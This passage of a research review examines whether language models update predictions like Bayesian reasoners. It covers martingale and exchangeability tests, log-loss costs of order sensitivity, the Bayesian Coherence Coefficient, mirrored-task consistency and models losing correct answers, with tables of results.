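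A Bayesian reasoner can also fail the test by considering rules in which order matters. After ten alternating flips that end in tails, the earlier reasoner who gave a 1% prior to "heads and tails alternate" puts the chance of heads at 98% for the next flip and about 2% for the one after. These predictions follow Bayes' rule exactly but violate the martingale property, because the reasoner doesn't treat the flips as exchangeable.

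Testing the martingale property also can't detect the forgetting that researchers found in the coin-flip studies. Suppose a predictor halves its old counts before adding each new flip, and its current counts are two heads and one tail. It gives heads a probability of 2/3. Another head would raise this to 80% and a tail would lower it to 40%, so the average, weighted by the predicted chance of each flip, is still 2/3. But the predictions depend heavily on the order of the flips. The predictor gives heads 44% after a further head and then a tail, and 67% after a tail and then a head. The spread statistic can reveal this forgetting, because a predictor that keeps discarding evidence doesn't become more certain at the Bayesian rate.

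In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in one reply, so that its earlier answers became part of the prompt. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five separately sampled answers in the prompt greatly reduced the shift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it. Longer continuations caused more problems in the coin results but not here, so drift doesn't always grow with length.

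### How much the violations cost

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models aren't exchangeable but argue that this may do little harm to their predictions. They measure the harm as a model's extra log-loss compared with a Bayesian predictor. For a single prediction, the expected extra loss is KL(b, q), where b is the Bayesian predictor's probability distribution and q is the model's.

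Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 60%. A model gives 50% when the examples come in one order and 70% when they come in another. This is a large violation of exchangeability, but the expected extra loss is only 0.029 bits for the first order and 0.033 for the second. Averaging the model's two predictions gives exactly 60% and removes the extra loss. Chlon and colleagues prove more generally that the average loss from using a single order equals the loss of the averaged prediction plus a nonnegative term that measures order sensitivity.

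They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on random sequences made from two or four different symbols, mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions to prevent extreme losses. After 256 symbols, the extra loss on two-symbol sequences was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 bits for the larger one. On four-symbol sequences, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits, respectively.

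With that many symbols, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same answer. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with a predictor that reports the observed frequencies. After four symbols drawn from a set of four, the 7B model's order-averaged predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the frequencies. After 256 symbols, the difference was 0.001 bits. Adding one to each count before calculating the frequencies removed nearly all of the difference, even for short sequences. Adding one is itself a Bayesian method, so the result is good evidence that the models smooth their counts, but not that they weigh hypotheses in any richer sense.

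The extra loss was larger on harder tasks. When the 7B model predicted the next digit in a regression problem with two input variables, its loss was still 0.32 bits above the Bayesian predictor's after 100 examples.

A model's predictions can become more consistent with each other while getting worse. Chlon and colleagues restarted the 7B model's position numbers at each example, which gave it less information about the order of the examples. The variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, but the model's log-loss rose by about 3%.

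Falck and colleagues show that the models they tested aren't exact Bayesian predictors for data whose order doesn't matter. In reply, Chlon and colleagues show that two other models come close to Bayesian log-loss on simple sequences. Both results can be true, because small errors compound when a model continues from its own output but not when it predicts the next item in real data. Chlon and colleagues' comparison again requires a reference distribution, because it measures extra loss relative to a chosen Bayesian predictor.

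### Updates that follow from a model's own judgements

A consistency test can also compare a model's change of belief with its own judgement of how strong the evidence is. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* does this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For two hypotheses A and B,

expected update = log [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

observed update = log [P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence)] − log [P(A) / P(B)].

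Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of one hypothesis over another by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses, whatever the prior. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. If a model assigns that preference four times the probability under Austen as under Shakespeare, the evidence should multiply the model's odds for Austen by four.

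The coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories. This measure of consistency rose with model size. The table also gives the slope, the average change in the observed update for each unit of expected update.

| Model | Parameters | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
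| GPT-2 | 1.61 billion | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 billion | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.09 billion | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.77 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

The slope matters too, because a model that made every update exactly half as large as it should be would still have a coefficient of 1. At the larger Llama model's slope of 0.457, evidence that should multiply the odds by four multiplies them by only about 1.9. Even the largest models in the table gave the evidence less than half the weight their own judgements implied. The study covers only pretrained models of up to about 15 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

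*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) makes a similar comparison using probabilities that GPT-4o and Claude reported. Both models' final probabilities were consistently lower than their own priors and likelihoods implied, although their errors were less spread out than those of human participants. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to games such as a version of poker. The researchers supply the probability of each action given the opponent's card, so a low score can also mean that the model's assumptions about how opponents play differ from theirs.

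*Martingale Score* (2025) measures, without using likelihoods, whether a model's initial belief in a claim predicts how that belief will change. If a model's confidence starts at 70% and predictably ends at 80%, it should have started at 80%. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the paper treats as entrenchment. But an overly cautious prior could also produce a positive score. If a model gives 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time, good evidence will raise its confidence on average even if the model updates correctly.

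### Mirrored tasks

The bit-flipped versions of F-ICL's tasks provide another consistency check. If the original examples map 0 to 00 and 1 to 01, the flipped examples map 1 to 11 and 0 to 10. A reasoner that treats the two symbols alike should solve both tasks or neither.

Ozelim and Zenil found a correlation of only 0.29 between solving a task and solving its twin. At that correlation, a model that solved 62% of all tasks, the panel's average with eight examples, would solve the twins of 73% of the tasks it solved and 44% of the tasks it failed. The median model gave exactly mirrored answers to only 52% of the pairs.

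An uneven result would be reasonable if the prior favoured one version of the rule. For example, the twin of a program that adds one to a binary number subtracts one, and a reasoner might well consider addition more likely. Even machine F treats twins differently before Ozelim and Zenil add the mirrored programs. But this explanation weakens once the examples have ruled out the alternatives.

The low correlation between twins could also come from general instability. Differently compressed or served copies of gpt-oss-20b saw the same questions, but their agreement on which tasks they solved was only 0.34, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement. If small changes to the weights alter that many answers, the low correlation may not come from how a model treats 0 and 1. It is still evidence against a stable procedure for inferring rules.

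### Losing a correct answer

F-ICL asks each induction question again as it adds examples, so a model can answer correctly at first and wrongly later. Across 98 complete runs of 120 tasks each, Ozelim and Zenil counted 13,702 changes from wrong to right (gains) and 6,545 from right to wrong (losses), or about one loss for every two gains. The F reference had 406 gains and 46 losses on 480 tasks, or about one loss for every nine gains. The ratios are more comparable than the counts, but they still come from different sets of tasks.

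A Bayesian reasoner can lose a correct answer even when the examples contain no errors. Ozelim and Zenil show this with three hypotheses. The true one has a prior weight of 0.20 and predicts answer A. A false one with a weight of 0.50 also predicts A, and another with a weight of 0.30 predicts B.

| Evidence | True hypothesis (A) | False hypothesis (A) | False hypothesis (B) | Most probable answer |
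|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A, with 70% |
| One example rules out the false hypothesis that predicts A | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | B, with 60% |
| Another example rules out the one that predicts B | 1 | 0 | 0 | A, with 100% |

The reasoner's answer goes from right to wrong and back to right, even though the weight it gives the true hypothesis rises throughout. Its first answer was right mainly because a false hypothesis happened to agree with the true one. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one is therefore not in itself an error in inference.

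The timing of the losses is more informative. All 46 of the F reference's losses came at the first or second example, and it had recovered from every one by the last example. The models ended with a wrong answer on 24% of the tasks they had solved at some point. Once every hypothesis that still fits the examples predicts the same answer, further examples can't change that answer. A prior with many more hypotheses than F could take longer to reach that point, so late losses don't exclude every Bayesian explanation. But they are hard to reconcile with a reasoner that gives short programs most of the weight.

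Losses also became more common after further training:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Trained for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 14B | 9 | 39 | 54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35 | 60 | 69 |

Ozelim and Zenil suggest that post-training makes models worse at holding on to a hypothesis. The counts of correct answers are better evidence of a change in rule learning than the fall in fidelity scores, which depended mostly on how models predicted the end symbol. But an answer must also have the right length to count as correct, so some of the losses could still come from models ending their answers in the wrong place.

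### Consistency without inference

A predictor can pass these tests without learning anything. If it gives heads a probability of 50% after any sequence of flips, even 100 heads in a row, it is exchangeable and satisfies the martingale property exactly. It is also a valid Bayesian predictor, with a prior that puts all its weight on a fair coin.

The keystroke reference is a similar case in F-ICL. It ignores the examples, so their order can't affect it, and it treats 0 and 1 alike, so it gives mirrored predictions on twin tasks. It never loses a correct answer because its predictions for a given question never change. Improving consistency could therefore move a model towards ignoring the examples, unless researchers also check that its predictions improve as it sees more of them.
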